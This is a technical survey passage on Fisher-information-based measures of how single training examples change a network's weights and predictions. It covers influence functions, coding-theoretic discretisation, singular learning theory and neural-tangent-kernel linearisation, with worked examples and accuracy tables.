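Harutyunyan and colleagues connect one version of SI to Cook's distance. If training ends with noise that spreads more widely in directions where the loss is flat, SI becomes proportional to $\Delta w^\top H\,\Delta w$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. For a linearised network with squared loss, F-SI has the same form but uses the Hessian of the loss on validation data, without the weight-decay term. The two measures therefore differ mainly in which inputs they use. Cook's distance is a good guide to prediction change if new inputs resemble the training inputs, but it cannot account for a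 deployment in which the input $(0,1)$ becomes rare.

Robust statisticians ask a related question about the worst case, namely how much a single observation could affect an estimate if its value could be anything. Frank Hampel and his co-authors discuss several ways to measure this in their book *Robust Statistics* (1986). One of them, the information-standardised sensitivity, takes the influence function at every possible observation $z$, measures its length with $F$, and reports the largest value:

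$$\gamma = \sup_z \sqrt{\mathrm{IF}(z)^\top F\,\mathrm{IF}(z)} .$$

If the model is correct, the influence function for maximum-likelihood estimation, which covers least squares and cross-entropy training, is $F^{-1}g$ up to sign. The expression under the root is then the self-influence $g^\top F^{-1}g$, so to first order no single example can have an F-SI above $\gamma^2/(2n^2)$. For ordinary least squares this limit is infinite, because a label can be arbitrarily far from the prediction. Standardising by $F$ also makes $\gamma$ independent of the coordinates used for the weights, unlike the plain length of the influence function.

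### Replacing the Hessian in the weight change

So far $F$ has converted a weight change into a prediction change. Many methods also use it to estimate the weight change itself, with $F$ on the training inputs in place of the Hessian. The estimate of F-SI then contains the Fisher matrix three times, for two distributions of inputs:

$$\text{F-SI}_1(z_i) \approx \frac{1}{2n^2}\,g_i^\top F_{\text{train}}^{-1}\,F_{\text{eval}}\,F_{\text{train}}^{-1}\,g_i .$$

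Lev and Wilson (2026), in *Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix*, compare the accuracy of Fisher-based and Hessian-based influence estimates. They also extend the theory to training objectives with non-differentiable penalties, such as the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Their preprint, *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024), bounds the distance between the estimated and the actual weights after removing one example. The bound assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out most neural networks. Two of its terms shrink as $1/n^2$. The third comes from replacing the Hessian, and has a factor of $1/n$ multiplied by a measure of the model's errors on the training data. Subtracting one estimate from the other shows where this term comes from:

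$$\frac1n\big(H^{-1} - F^{-1}\big)g_i = -\frac1n\,H^{-1}(H-F)\,F^{-1}g_i .$$

The difference $H - F$ is the residual part of the Hessian. Removing one example changes the weights by an amount of order $1/n$, so the relative error from using $F$ in place of $H$ does not disappear with more data unless the residual part also shrinks. If a model has one weight, with $H = 1$ and $F = 0.8$, the Fisher-based estimate of the weight change is 25% larger than the Hessian-based one, whether the training set has a hundred examples or a million.

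In return, $F$ takes less computation to use than the Hessian and has no negative eigenvalues. Lev and Wilson estimate that multiplying a vector by the Hessian takes about as much computation as four evaluations of the model, and multiplying it by $F$ about as much as three. The difference was larger in their experiment with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, where computing influence scores took 638 seconds on average with $F$ and 1,501 with the Hessian. With a small convolutional network, it took 283 seconds with $F$ and 311 with the Hessian.

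They trained these two networks to tell aeroplanes from cars, then scored each training image's influence on the 30 test images with the highest loss. The most influential training images were the same with both matrices, and the scores differed by less than 20% of the largest score. They did not retrain the networks to check the scores, so these results show that the two estimates are interchangeable in this test, but they do not show that either is accurate.

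In a cross-validation experiment, Lev and Wilson could compare their estimates with the actual test loss. They trained a network with 30,000 hidden units to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and estimated the test loss by removing a fifth of the training data at a time. The Fisher-based estimates followed the actual test loss over ten epochs of training, while the Hessian-based ones were unstable and gave invalid values. The network had almost no weight decay, so Lev and Wilson expected the Hessian to be hard to invert. The result is therefore better evidence that $F$ is stable in difficult conditions than that it is more accurate in general.

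### When the approximation fails

Everything derived from $\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w$ assumes that the weight change is small enough for the Jacobian to stay roughly constant along the way. The exact change in the outputs uses the Jacobian averaged over the straight line between the two sets of weights:

$$f_{w+\Delta w}(x) - f_w(x) = \Big(\int_0^1 J_{w+t\Delta w}(x)\,dt\Big)\,\Delta w .$$

If the Jacobian changes a lot, $F$ at the starting point can greatly overestimate or underestimate the prediction change. Swapping the two hidden units of the network in the previous section changed the weights $(a_1,b_1,a_2,b_2)$ from $(1,2,3,1)$ to $(3,1,1,2)$ without changing any prediction. For positive $x$, the Jacobian at the starting weights is $(2,1,1,3)\,x$, and multiplying it by the weight change $(2,-1,-2,1)$ gives a predicted output change of $4x$. The same calculation at the new weights gives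 $-4x$. The estimated prediction change is therefore $16\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ from either end, although the actual change is zero. Computing $F$ at both ends and checking that the two estimates agree would not reveal the error.

$F$ can also miss a change in predictions, because a null direction guarantees almost no change only for small steps. For example, the model $f(x) = abx$ has a Jacobian of zero at the weights $(a,b) = (0,0)$, so $F$ is zero and every direction is null, but moving both weights to 1 changes the output from 0 to $x$.

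With softmax outputs, $F$ varies even in a linearised network, because $F_{\text{out}}$ depends on the predicted probabilities. Suppose removing an example moves the gap between two scores from 0 to 5, so that one label's probability rises from 50% to 99.3%. The estimated KL divergence is 3.1 nats with $F$ computed at the start and 0.08 nats with $F$ computed at the end. The actual KL divergence is 1.8 nats in one direction and 0.65 nats in the other.

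The choice of divergence also matters for changes of this size. Jukić and Titov compare the KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance, $1 - \sum_c \sqrt{p_c q_c}$. Both are approximately proportional to $\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w$ when $p$ and $q$ are close. When $p$ and $q$ have little overlap, the KL divergence can grow without limit, while the squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 1.

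$\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w$ can overstate the prediction change when an altered batch causes two training runs to end up far apart in weight space. Much of $\Delta w$ may then come from movement along curved paths of networks that make nearly the same predictions.

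## What the prediction view implies about discretising the weights

If $F$ has a small eigenvalue, the weights can move a long way along the corresponding eigenvector before the predictions change noticeably, so there is little reason to specify the weights precisely in that direction. The Fisher information matrix therefore indicates how finely to discretise the weights, as well as converting weight changes into prediction changes. Coding theorists reached a similar rule for statistical models long before Harutyunyan and colleagues applied it to the influence of training examples.

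### Noise as a blurred grid

Rounding weights to two decimal places turns 0.5012 and 0.5049 into the same number. The noise in smooth sample information (SI) has a similar but more gradual effect. Suppose an observer sees a weight after Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ is added, and has to guess which of two equally likely values it had before. If the two values are $c$ standard deviations apart, the best guess is right with probability $\Phi(c/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is 52% for values a tenth of a standard deviation apart, 69% for values one apart, and over 99.9999% for values ten apart.

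Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore describe the smoothing as "a form of soft-discretization". The standard deviation acts as the cell width, and if a single weight moves by $c$ cells, SI is $c^2/2$. Rounding to two decimals separates 0.5049 from 0.5051 because a cell boundary lies between them. Noise has no such boundaries, so only the distance between the values matters.

### Cells with equal effects on the predictions

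To find the cells that correspond to the prediction view, set SI equal to the Fisher approximation of F-SI for every possible weight change:

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta w = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w \quad\text{for all } \Delta w, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \Sigma = \sigma^2 F^{-1}.$$

Along an eigenvector of $F$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the cells are narrower in directions where the predictions are more sensitive. A step of one cell width in any direction changes the outputs by $\sigma$ (root mean square over the evaluation distribution), since $\lambda \cdot \sigma^2/\lambda = \sigma^2$.

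In the eleven-example regression, suppose again that one evaluation input in 10,000 is $(0,1)$, so that the diagonal entries of $F$ are 0.9999 and 0.0001. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the cells are about 0.1 wide for $w_1$ and 10 wide for $w_2$. Removing example B changes $w_1$ by 0.1, which is one cell, while removing example A changes $w_2$ by 1, which is a tenth of a cell. SI is therefore 0.5 nats for B and 0.005 nats for A. With noise of variance 1 on both weights, it was 0.005 nats for B and 0.5 nats for A.

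In this regression each eigenvector of $F$ involves only one weight. Usually they mix many weights, and then a single weight has no unique cell width. Suppose two nearly identical features feed the same output, so that

$$F = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.99\\ 0.99 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Changing one weight by $\sigma$ while the other stays fixed changes the output by $\sigma$. But a change in the other weight can cancel most of this effect, so under $\Sigma = \sigma^2F^{-1}$ each weight on its own has a standard deviation of about $7\sigma$. For rounding the weights one at a time, $\sigma$ is the appropriate width, because independent rounding errors do not reliably cancel. The larger width, $7\sigma$, describes how poorly the outputs determine either weight.

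### Three choices of smoothing covariance

Equal noise in all directions is the simplest choice. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest two other covariances for the noise, the inverse Fisher matrix and one that comes from the training algorithm.

The random batches in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) usually keep the weights jittering around the minimum if the step size is constant. Consider one weight at a distance $u$ from its optimum. Let $h$ be the curvature of the mean loss, $\eta$ the step size, $b$ the batch size and $C$ the variance of the gradient across examples. A step turns $u$ into $(1-\eta h)u$ plus noise of variance $\eta^2C/b$. Once the jitter is steady, its variance $v$ is the same before and after a step:

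$$v = (1-\eta h)^2\,v + \frac{\eta^2 C}{b}, \qquad\text{so for small } \eta \qquad 2hv \approx \frac{\eta}{b}\,C .$$

With many weights, $C$ becomes the covariance matrix of the gradients, and the steady-state covariance $\Sigma$ solves a continuous Lyapunov equation:

$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{b}\,C .$$

Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that, for a linearised network with squared loss and weight decay, SI with this $\Sigma$ equals the sample information of steady-state SGD without added noise. The proof assumes that $C$ is roughly constant near the minimum and that removing the example does not change $\Sigma$. The randomness of the batches could easily have produced a weight change much smaller than one of these cells. Solving the equation takes time proportional to $d^3$, or roughly $10^{21}$ operations for ten million weights.

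The shape of the jitter depends on the gradient noise. Langevin dynamics adds the same noise in every direction, so $C$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and $\Sigma^{-1}$ is proportional to the training Hessian. The cells are then wide where the training loss is flat. Ordinary SGD can behave quite differently. If a linear model's labels scatter around its predictions with the same variance $r^2$ for every input, then without weight decay $C = r^2H$, and the solution is

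$$\Sigma = \frac{\eta r^2}{2b}\,I .$$

The gradient noise is stronger in steep directions, but so is the pull back towards the minimum. These two effects cancel, so SGD again produces equal noise in the weights in all directions.

The eleven-example regression shows a more serious problem. The model fits A exactly, so at the minimum every example's gradient with respect to $w_2$ is zero, and SGD does not make $w_2$ fluctuate. The cell width for $w_2$ is therefore zero, which makes the SI of A infinite. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that $C$ has no inverse whenever the number of examples times the number of outputs is smaller than the number of weights, so large networks can have the same problem.

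In the table, the scale of the noise makes the cell width for $w_1$ about 0.1 in every row.

| Smoothing covariance | What sets the relative widths | Width for $w_1$ | Width for $w_2$ | Cells moved without B | Cells moved without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Langevin steady state | Curvature of the training loss | 0.105 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 3 |
| SGD steady state | Curvature and gradient noise in training | 0.095 | 0 | 1.05 | Infinite |
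| Inverse Fisher | Sensitivity on the evaluation distribution | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

A different mix of evaluation inputs would change only the last row. If the mix matched the training data, $F$ would equal the training Hessian for this linear model, so the inverse Fisher widths would equal the Langevin widths.

### How precisely to state a parameter

Coding theorists ask how many digits of a parameter are worth sending. In a two-part code, a sender first transmits the parameters of a statistical model and then the data, encoded using that model. Sending more digits of the parameters makes the first part longer but can make the second part shorter.

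Suppose there is one parameter, somewhere in a range of length $R$, and the sender rounds it to a grid with spacing $\delta$. Stating a grid point takes $\log(R/\delta)$ nats. The squared rounding error averages $\delta^2/12$, which lengthens the code for $n$ observations by about $nF\delta^2/24$ nats, where $F$ is the Fisher information in one observation. The total is smallest when

$$-\frac1\delta + \frac{nF\delta}{12} = 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta = \sqrt{\frac{12}{nF}} .$$

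For the mean of 100 measurements with variance 1, the best spacing is about 0.35, and with 10,000 measurements it is about 0.035. The spacing depends on $F$ in the same way as the F-SI cells do, but it also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Chris Wallace and Peter Freeman based an estimation method on this trade-off in 1987. *False Oracles and SMML Estimators* (Wallace, 1996) describes the method's aim as choosing a hypothesis and parameter estimates that together allow a concise encoding of the data. *Some notes on Rissanen's stochastic complexity* (Qian and Künsch, 1998) shows that setting the grid according to the Fisher information is optimal for one class of two-part codes.

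Jorma Rissanen approached the problem with fewer assumptions. Lanterman (2000), in *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*, explains that Wallace minimised the expected code length under an assumed distribution of the data. Rissanen did not want to assume that any of the candidate models had produced the data, so he minimised the worst-case excess over the best-fitting parameters. For large samples the results are similar. Rissanen's 1996 formula for this excess, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) uses to measure model complexity, is

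$$\frac d2 \log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log\int \sqrt{\det F(w)}\;dw .$$

For a coin with an unknown probability of heads $p$, the Fisher information is $1/(p(1-p))$ and the integral is $\pi$. With 1,000 tosses the formula gives about 3.7 nats, which is about the logarithm of 40. In effect, 1,000 tosses are enough to distinguish about 40 values of $p$, and 4,000 tosses are enough to distinguish about 80.

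Balasubramanian (1997), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, derives this kind of count directly. Take two nearby settings of the parameters and $n$ observations drawn from one of them. An observer's chance of mistaking one setting for the other falls roughly as $e^{-nD}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The two are therefore hard to tell apart if $D$ is below some constant $c$ divided by $n$. Since $D \approx \frac12\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w$, the indistinguishable settings fill an ellipsoid with volume

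$$\Big(\frac{2\pi c}{n}\Big)^{d/2}\frac{1}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det F}} .$$

The number of regions of this size in the parameter space is proportional to $n^{d/2}\int\sqrt{\det F}\,dw$. The logarithm of this number grows with the amount of data as Rissanen's formula does, and depends on $F$ through the same integral. Balasubramanian uses the count to justify the Jeffreys prior, a probability distribution over parameters proportional to $\sqrt{\det F}$, because this prior gives equal weight to every distinguishable distribution.

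### Why F-SI is not a code length

In Rissanen's theory, $n$ determines the scale of the cells, while Harutyunyan and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 1 regardless of the size of the training set. A score of 0.01 nats therefore does not mean that the example accounts for 0.01 nats of any particular description of the weights.

Giving F-SI the scale of the coding cells would not turn its scores into shares of the description length either. Suppose that $\Sigma = F^{-1}/n$, that the evaluation inputs follow the training distribution, and that the model describes the data correctly. The influence function estimates the weight change as $\frac1nF^{-1}g_i$, so

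$$\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top (nF)\,\Delta w \approx \frac{1}{2n}\,g_i^\top F^{-1}g_i .$$

The average of $g_i^\top F^{-1}g_i$ over the examples is about $d$, so the scores of all $n$ examples add up to about $d/2$ nats. Stating the weights takes about $\frac d2\log n$ nats, which is nearly 14 times as much for a million examples. The scores add up to less because each one measures only what its example adds once the others are known, and most of what determines the weights is common to many examples.

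A typical example also moves the weights by much less than one coding cell. The weight change shrinks as $1/n$ and the cells only as $1/\sqrt n$, so with a million examples a typical change in any one direction is about a thousandth of a cell. On a hard grid, removing such an example would usually appear to have no effect, but the blurred grid still gives the example a small score.

### The total information in the weights

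Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, apply the coding argument to the weights of a network as a whole. They choose one distribution $P$ for the weights before seeing the data and another, $Q$, centred on the trained weights. The complexity of the task is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[L(w)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

where $L$ is the total training loss and $\beta$ is the price of a nat. Spreading $Q$ more widely raises the expected loss, but up to a point it reduces the number of nats needed to describe the weights.

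Let $P$ be a Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$ in every direction and $Q$ a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. Near a minimum, the noise raises the loss by about $\frac12\mathrm{tr}(H_L\Sigma)$, where $H_L$ is the Hessian of the total loss. The part of the KL divergence that depends on $\Sigma$ is $\frac12\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\tau^2 - \frac12\log\det\Sigma$. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

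$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{H_L}{\beta} + \frac{I}{\tau^2} .$$

The published formula has $2H_L/\beta$ because the paper's Taylor expansion omits the factor of one half. If the network predicts most training examples correctly, the Fisher matrix can replace the Hessian, which gives the same cells as F-SI but with a limit on their size. In a direction where the loss is flat, the cell width is $\tau$, the spread assumed before seeing any data.

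In one experiment, Achille and colleagues trained a convolutional network on two datasets that differed by a single example, using the same seed and initial weights. They plotted both training paths on a plane, with an ellipse representing the inverse Fisher matrix. The paths ended close together relative to the ellipse, and they took this as a sign that the network was not memorising the example. F-SI also compares the distance that an example moves the weights with a distance set by $F$.

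### No single grid

One difficulty with the grid is that its cells differ in width. For the coin, the widths in $p$ are proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the cells are about five times as wide at 0.5 as at 0.01. Substituting $p = \sin^2\varphi$ removes this unevenness, because the Fisher information for $\varphi$ is 4 everywhere and equal steps in $\varphi$ are therefore equally distinguishable.

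Such a coordinate always exists for a single parameter with positive Fisher information. For two or more parameters, such coordinates usually do not exist, for the same reason that no flat map shows every distance on a globe correctly. For example, they do not exist for the normal distributions with unknown mean and standard deviation. The matrix $\sigma^2F^{-1}$ therefore describes the cells only near one set of weights, and Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that it depends on those weights.

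The exact definition of F-SI needs no grid over the weights, because it adds noise to the outputs, with the same $\sigma$ everywhere. Equal cells in output space become unequal only when mapped back to the weights. A linearised network with squared loss has the same $F$ at all weights, so one grid is enough.

### Unbounded cells, the pseudo-inverse and damping

Large networks also have null directions, along which $F$ has an eigenvalue of zero and the formula $\sigma/\sqrt\lambda$ gives an infinite width. $F$ then has no inverse, which is a problem for anything that needs $\Sigma$ itself, such as adding the noise or counting the cells. F-SI can still be calculated, because its approximation contains $F$ rather than $F^{-1}$.

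One remedy is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. Used as a covariance, it does the opposite of what the prediction view requires, because it gives no noise to directions that don't affect the predictions. Cells would be infinitely fine in those directions, and an example that moved the weights even slightly along one of them would have an infinite SI. The result is also unstable when eigenvalues are tiny. With $\sigma = 1$, an eigenvalue of $10^{-12}$ gives a cell width of a million, but the width becomes zero if the software rounds that eigenvalue down to zero.

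Damping adds a small positive number $\alpha$ to every eigenvalue, so that $\Sigma = \sigma^2(F+\alpha I)^{-1}$ and no cell is wider than $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$. The formula of Achille and colleagues has this form, with $\tau$ setting the amount of damping. But damping also brings back part of the plain weight change:

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta w = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w + \alpha\,\|\Delta w\|^2\big) .$$

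Suppose the model in the eleven-example regression never receives the input $(0,1)$ when it is used. The expression in brackets is then $\alpha$ for A and $0.01(1+\alpha)$ for B. A has no effect on any prediction that matters, yet it outranks B when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.0101. A very large $\alpha$ gives the same ranking as equal noise. Anyone ranking examples by prediction change therefore needs a reason beyond numerical convenience for the amount of damping they choose.

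### Effective dimension

Null directions also break Rissanen's formula. If $F$ is singular everywhere, its determinant is zero, and the logarithm of the integral is minus infinity. Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, avoid this by adding the identity matrix before taking the determinant. Their measure of how many parameters are active is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2}{\log\nu}\,\log\Big(\frac1V\int\sqrt{\det(I+\nu\bar F(w))}\;dw\Big), \qquad \nu = \frac{\gamma n}{2\pi\log n},$$

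where $V$ is the volume of the parameter space, $\bar F$ is $F$ rescaled so that its average eigenvalue is 1, and $\gamma$ is a constant no greater than 1. If $F$ is the same everywhere, each eigenvalue $\bar\lambda$ of $\bar F$ contributes $\log(1+\nu\bar\lambda)/\log\nu$. A null direction contributes nothing, and with enough data any other direction contributes about 1.

The effective dimension can approach its limit very slowly as the number of examples grows. For the regression with one $(0,1)$ input in 10,000 and $\gamma = 1$, it is about 1.2 with a million examples and 1.5 with a billion, and its limit is 2. In general, the limit is the highest rank that $F$ reaches anywhere in the parameter space.

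Training selects one small region of that space, so Abbas and colleagues also define a local version that averages over a ball around the trained weights. In their experiments, the local version and the generalisation error both fell as networks grew larger, and both rose as they randomised more of the training labels.

### Singular learning theory

Effective dimension counts directions by their first-order effect, which can be misleading where $F$ is singular. The model $f(x) = w^2x$ has the derivative $2wx$, so $F$ is zero at $w = 0$ and the formula gives an infinite cell. But if $\mathbb{E}[x^2]=1$, the output stays within 0.01 of zero only while $|w|$ is at most 0.1, so the true cell is finite. Its width is proportional to $\sqrt\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$, so making $\sigma$ a hundred times smaller makes the cell only ten times narrower.

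Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with such cases by measuring volumes instead of inverting $F$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights near an optimum whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\kappa}\,\Big(\log\frac1\epsilon\Big)^{m-1},$$

where $\kappa$ is the learning coefficient, also known as the real log canonical threshold, $m$ is a whole number called its multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. (Most of the literature writes $\lambda$ for the learning coefficient.) In a regular model, where $F$ has an inverse and only one set of weights is optimal, the region is an ellipsoid and $\kappa = d/2$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that $\kappa$ is smaller than $d/2$ whenever the optimal weights form a curve or a surface.

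| Model | Correct output | $d/2$ | $\kappa$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with independent inputs | Any output the model can produce | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1x$, with $w_2$ unused | Any output the model can produce | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $abx$ | Always 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| $w^2x$ | Always 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

The learning coefficient can differ between points that compute the same function, and *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concludes that understanding a singular model requires studying its singularities point by point. The model $abx$ is a small version of low-rank adaptation, which also learns a product of two sets of weights. The table gives the coefficient at the origin, where the lines $a=0$ and $b=0$ cross. Elsewhere on either line, $\kappa$ is still 1/2, but $m$ is 1.

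Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, join this theory to description length. They do not lay a grid over the weights. Their two-part code covers the set of distributions that the model can express with a finite number of representatives, so that every distribution lies within a divergence $\epsilon$ of one of them. A representative costs

$$\log\frac{\text{volume of the whole weight space}}{V(\epsilon)}$$

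nats to state, so it has a short code if many settings of the weights come close to it. This differs from Balasubramanian's count, in which all distinguishable distributions weigh the same. With $\epsilon$ proportional to $1/n$, as in the earlier codes, the total excess is

$$\kappa\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

plus a term that stays bounded as $n$ grows. In a regular model the first term is $\frac d2\log n$, and an ordinary rectangular grid with spacing proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ achieves it. In a singular one, as *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) points out, using $d/2$ in place of $\kappa$ makes the penalty too large by $(d/2-\kappa)\log n$. For the model with one unused weight and a million examples, that is about 7 nats.

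The theory also gives a rough answer to how finely to store each weight. Urdshals and colleagues equate the volume of a grid cell with $V(\epsilon)$ and find that a loss tolerance of $\epsilon$ requires about

$$\frac{\kappa}{d}\,\log_2\frac1\epsilon$$

bits per weight. They acknowledge that equal volume is only a stand-in for the real requirement, which is that the cell fit inside the low-loss region. The Fisher cell in the eleven-example regression is 0.1 wide in one direction and 10 in the other. A square of the same area has sides of length 1, which is ten times too wide for $w_1$. A grid with equal spacing in all directions needs more bits than the volume suggests, and one adapted to $F$ would need fewer.

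They tested the link on Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights. At each checkpoint they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats per token. Over a large part of training, this number was linearly related to the estimated learning coefficient, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The result is encouraging but not conclusive. Both quantities increased during training, and two steadily rising series can correlate closely without a direct connection. The loss tolerance is also far from the limit of small $\epsilon$ in which the theory holds, although other tolerances gave similar results. Finally, the true learning coefficients of large transformers are unknown, and the estimates depend on the sampling algorithm's settings.

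The learning coefficient describes the whole region around a solution rather than the change one training example makes, so it cannot replace $F$ in a score for individual examples. It is also unclear what the coefficient means for networks trained by gradient descent. Watanabe's results concern Bayesian prediction, which averages over all settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability. According to *Math for AI safety*, it is a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

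## Estimating both changes without retraining

Scoring every example in a dataset of 1,000 by retraining takes 1,001 training runs. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid the extra runs by replacing the network with its linearised version, for which training has an exact solution. Influence functions keep the original network but use only its behaviour close to the trained weights, and in deep networks they estimate something other than the leave-one-out change.

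### Training a linearised network

A linearised network keeps the Jacobian it had at the initial weights $w_0$ throughout training:

$$f_w(x) = f_0(x) + J(x)\,(w - w_0).$$

Let $J_X$ stack the Jacobians of all the training inputs, and let $r$ hold the errors on the training set (labels minus outputs). With the squared loss, very small steps and a learning rate of $\eta$, the weights change at the rate $\eta J_X^\top r$. The outputs on the training inputs then change at the rate $\eta\,\Theta\,r$, where $\Theta = J_X J_X^\top$, so the errors obey

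$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\eta\,\Theta\,r, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad r_t = e^{-\eta\Theta t}\,r_0 .$$

Adding up the weight changes until time $t$ gives the weights, and multiplying by $J(x)$ gives the output for any input:

$$w_t = w_0 + J_X^\top\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta\Theta t}\big)\,r_0,$$

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta\Theta t}\big)\,r_0, \qquad \Theta(x,X) = J(x)J_X^\top .$$

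(The main text of the 2021 paper omits $w_0$ from the weight formula and gives the opposite sign. The appendix has the correct version.) If weight decay pulls the weights towards $w_0$ with strength $\lambda$, $\Theta + \lambda I$ replaces $\Theta$ in the inverse and the exponential.

The matrix $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. For a network with one output, it has a row and a column for each training example. The entry for two examples is the dot product of their output gradients, and it determines how much a training step on one example changes the output for the other.

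Unlike the influence-function formula, these solutions apply even when training has not finished. In the eleven-example regression, they give $w_1 = 0.1(1-e^{-10\eta t})$ and $w_2 = 1-e^{-\eta t}$. The weight $w_2$ approaches its final value more slowly because only example A contributes to its gradient. If training stops at $\eta t = 0.1$, the squared weight change is 0.0091 for A and 0.0040 for B, a ratio of 2.3, compared with 100 after full training.

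### Removing an example from the kernel

Leaving out example $i$ deletes one row and one column of $\Theta$. Inverting the smaller matrix from scratch takes about $n^3$ operations, but the old inverse $M = \Theta^{-1}$ provides a shortcut. If $m_i$ is column $i$ of $M$ and $m_{ii}$ is its $i$th entry, then

$$M_{-i} = M - \frac{m_i\,m_i^\top}{m_{ii}}$$

contains the inverse of the smaller kernel, with zeros in row and column $i$. This takes about $n^2$ operations, a thousandth as many for 1,000 examples. If training stops early, the exponential needs a similar update.

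After full training, the weights are $w_0 + J_X^\top\beta$ with $\beta = M r_0$, so each example has one coefficient. Removing example $i$ changes the coefficients by $\Delta\beta = (M_{-i} - M)\,r_0$, and the change in the output at $x$ is

$$\Theta(x,X)\,\Delta\beta .$$

This formula contains kernel entries and errors but no weights.

For example, take a model with three weights and an initial output of zero everywhere. Its two training examples have the Jacobians $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ and the labels 3 and 0. Then

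$$\Theta = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta = (2,-1), \qquad \beta_{-2} = (1.5,\,0).$$

A test input with the Jacobian $(0,1,0)$ has a kernel value of 1 with each training example. Its prediction is $2-1=1$ with both examples and 1.5 without the second, so the squared change is 0.25. The calculation would be just as short for a network with a million weights and the same kernel.

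The kernel also gives the squared length of the weight change, since $\|J_X^\top\Delta\beta\|^2 = \Delta\beta^\top\Theta\,\Delta\beta$, which is 1.5 in the example. SI with equal noise in all directions is therefore as easy to compute as F-SI. SI takes more computation when the smoothing covariance requires work on $d \times d$ matrices, as it does for the steady state of stochastic gradient descent.

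Network size still matters when building the kernel. For 1,000 images and one output, the full Jacobians of ResNet-18 contain about 11 billion numbers. Building the kernel requires only their dot products, which random projections preserve approximately. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that 2,000 randomly chosen weights per layer were enough. They sampled each layer separately because gradients can be much larger in some layers than in others. After that, network size affects the amount of computation only through a single pass over the training set.

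The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the dataset instead. Scoring all $n$ examples takes about $n^3$ operations even with the shortcut, and for a million examples the kernel alone has a trillion entries.

### How accurate the estimates were in 2021

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the estimates on two tasks, telling handwritten 4s from 9s and cats from dogs, with 1,000 training examples each. They retrained each network with one example left out at a time and measured the squared change in the weights and in the predictions on validation images. The table shows the Pearson correlations between these measured changes and the estimates. "Lin." stands for linearisation and "IF" for influence functions.

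| Network | Weight decay | Weights, Lin. | Weights, IF | Predictions, Lin. | Predictions, IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network, digits, from scratch | No | 0.987 | 0.935 | 0.993 | 0.920 |
| Small convolutional, digits, from scratch | No | 0.193 | 0.319 | 0.033 | 0.647 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pretrained | No | 0.870 | 0.736 | 0.875 | 0.770 |
| ResNet-18, cats and dogs, pretrained | No | 0.895 | 0.675 | 0.877 | 0.530 |
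| ResNet-50, cats and dogs, pretrained | No | 0.968 | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.715 |
| Wide network, digits, from scratch | Yes | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Small convolutional, digits, from scratch | Yes | −0.012 | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.407 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pretrained | Yes | 0.964 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-18, cats and dogs, pretrained | Yes | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.753 |
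| ResNet-50, cats and dogs, pretrained | Yes | 0.816 | 0.912 | 0.519 | 0.506 |

Linearisation works well if the weights stay close to their initial values, as they tend to in wide or pretrained networks. It failed for the small convolutional network trained from scratch, whose Jacobian presumably changed a lot during training. Linearisation was about 30 times faster than influence functions in these tests.

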